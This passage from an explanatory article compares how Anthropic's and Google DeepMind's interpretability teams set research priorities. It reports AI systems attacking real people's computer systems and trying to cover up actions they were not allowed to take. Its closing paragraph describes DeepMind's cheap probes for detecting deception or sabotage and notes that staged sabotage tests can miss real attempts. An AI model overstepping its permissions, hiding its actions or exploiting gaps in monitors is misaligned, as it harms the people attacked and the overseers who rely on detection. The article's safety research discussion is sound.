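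The other main reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has recently put significant effort into answering them, including after a security test by AISI. Each investigation needs to explain a known event rather than the whole model. Lindsey also wants to be able to explain the causes clearly to the public, which would be difficult if the explanation involved hundreds of thousands of neurons.

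Alongside monitoring and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, Anthropic's team plans to continue basic research into how models think and how what they learn in training generalises. It also wants to describe a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, so research no longer has to start from the smallest components. These plans still allow for open-ended research. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues described Lindsey as wary of focusing too much on objective tasks, which he found useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful while exploring.

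Lindsey's reasons are about what safety work needs now, and they would apply even if complete understanding were possible in ten years. The change shows that two leading teams have made similar judgements about where to put their effort, but it is weaker evidence that the ambitious approach can't work.

### The premise that divides the two views

The two sides agree that no one has a near-complete account of a large model, and both want AI agents to take over more of the research. Nanda and colleagues don't ask others to stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They would like it to be one approach among many, and would welcome a complicated method from that research if it verifiably worked. They don't deny that clearing a model would take a far more complete explanation than anyone has now, but they have chosen goals that don't require one.

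The main disagreement is over whether researchers can reach a near-complete account of a model before they need it. If they could do so soon and with reasonable resources, the pragmatic side would have good reason to want it, since it would answer questions nobody had thought to ask. Otherwise, the strongest argument for completeness shows only that inspecting a model won't be enough to establish that it is safe, and developers would have to rely on other safeguards.

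Google DeepMind's team plans for that possibility. It wants to run probes alongside a model that use little compute and detect signs of deception or sabotage, and then to investigate anything they flag more closely. The team assumes from the start that the model might be misaligned. The probes can miss things too, but a developer can estimate how many sabotage attempts they would catch by staging some and counting. The estimate could be wrong because a real attempt might look different from the staged ones.
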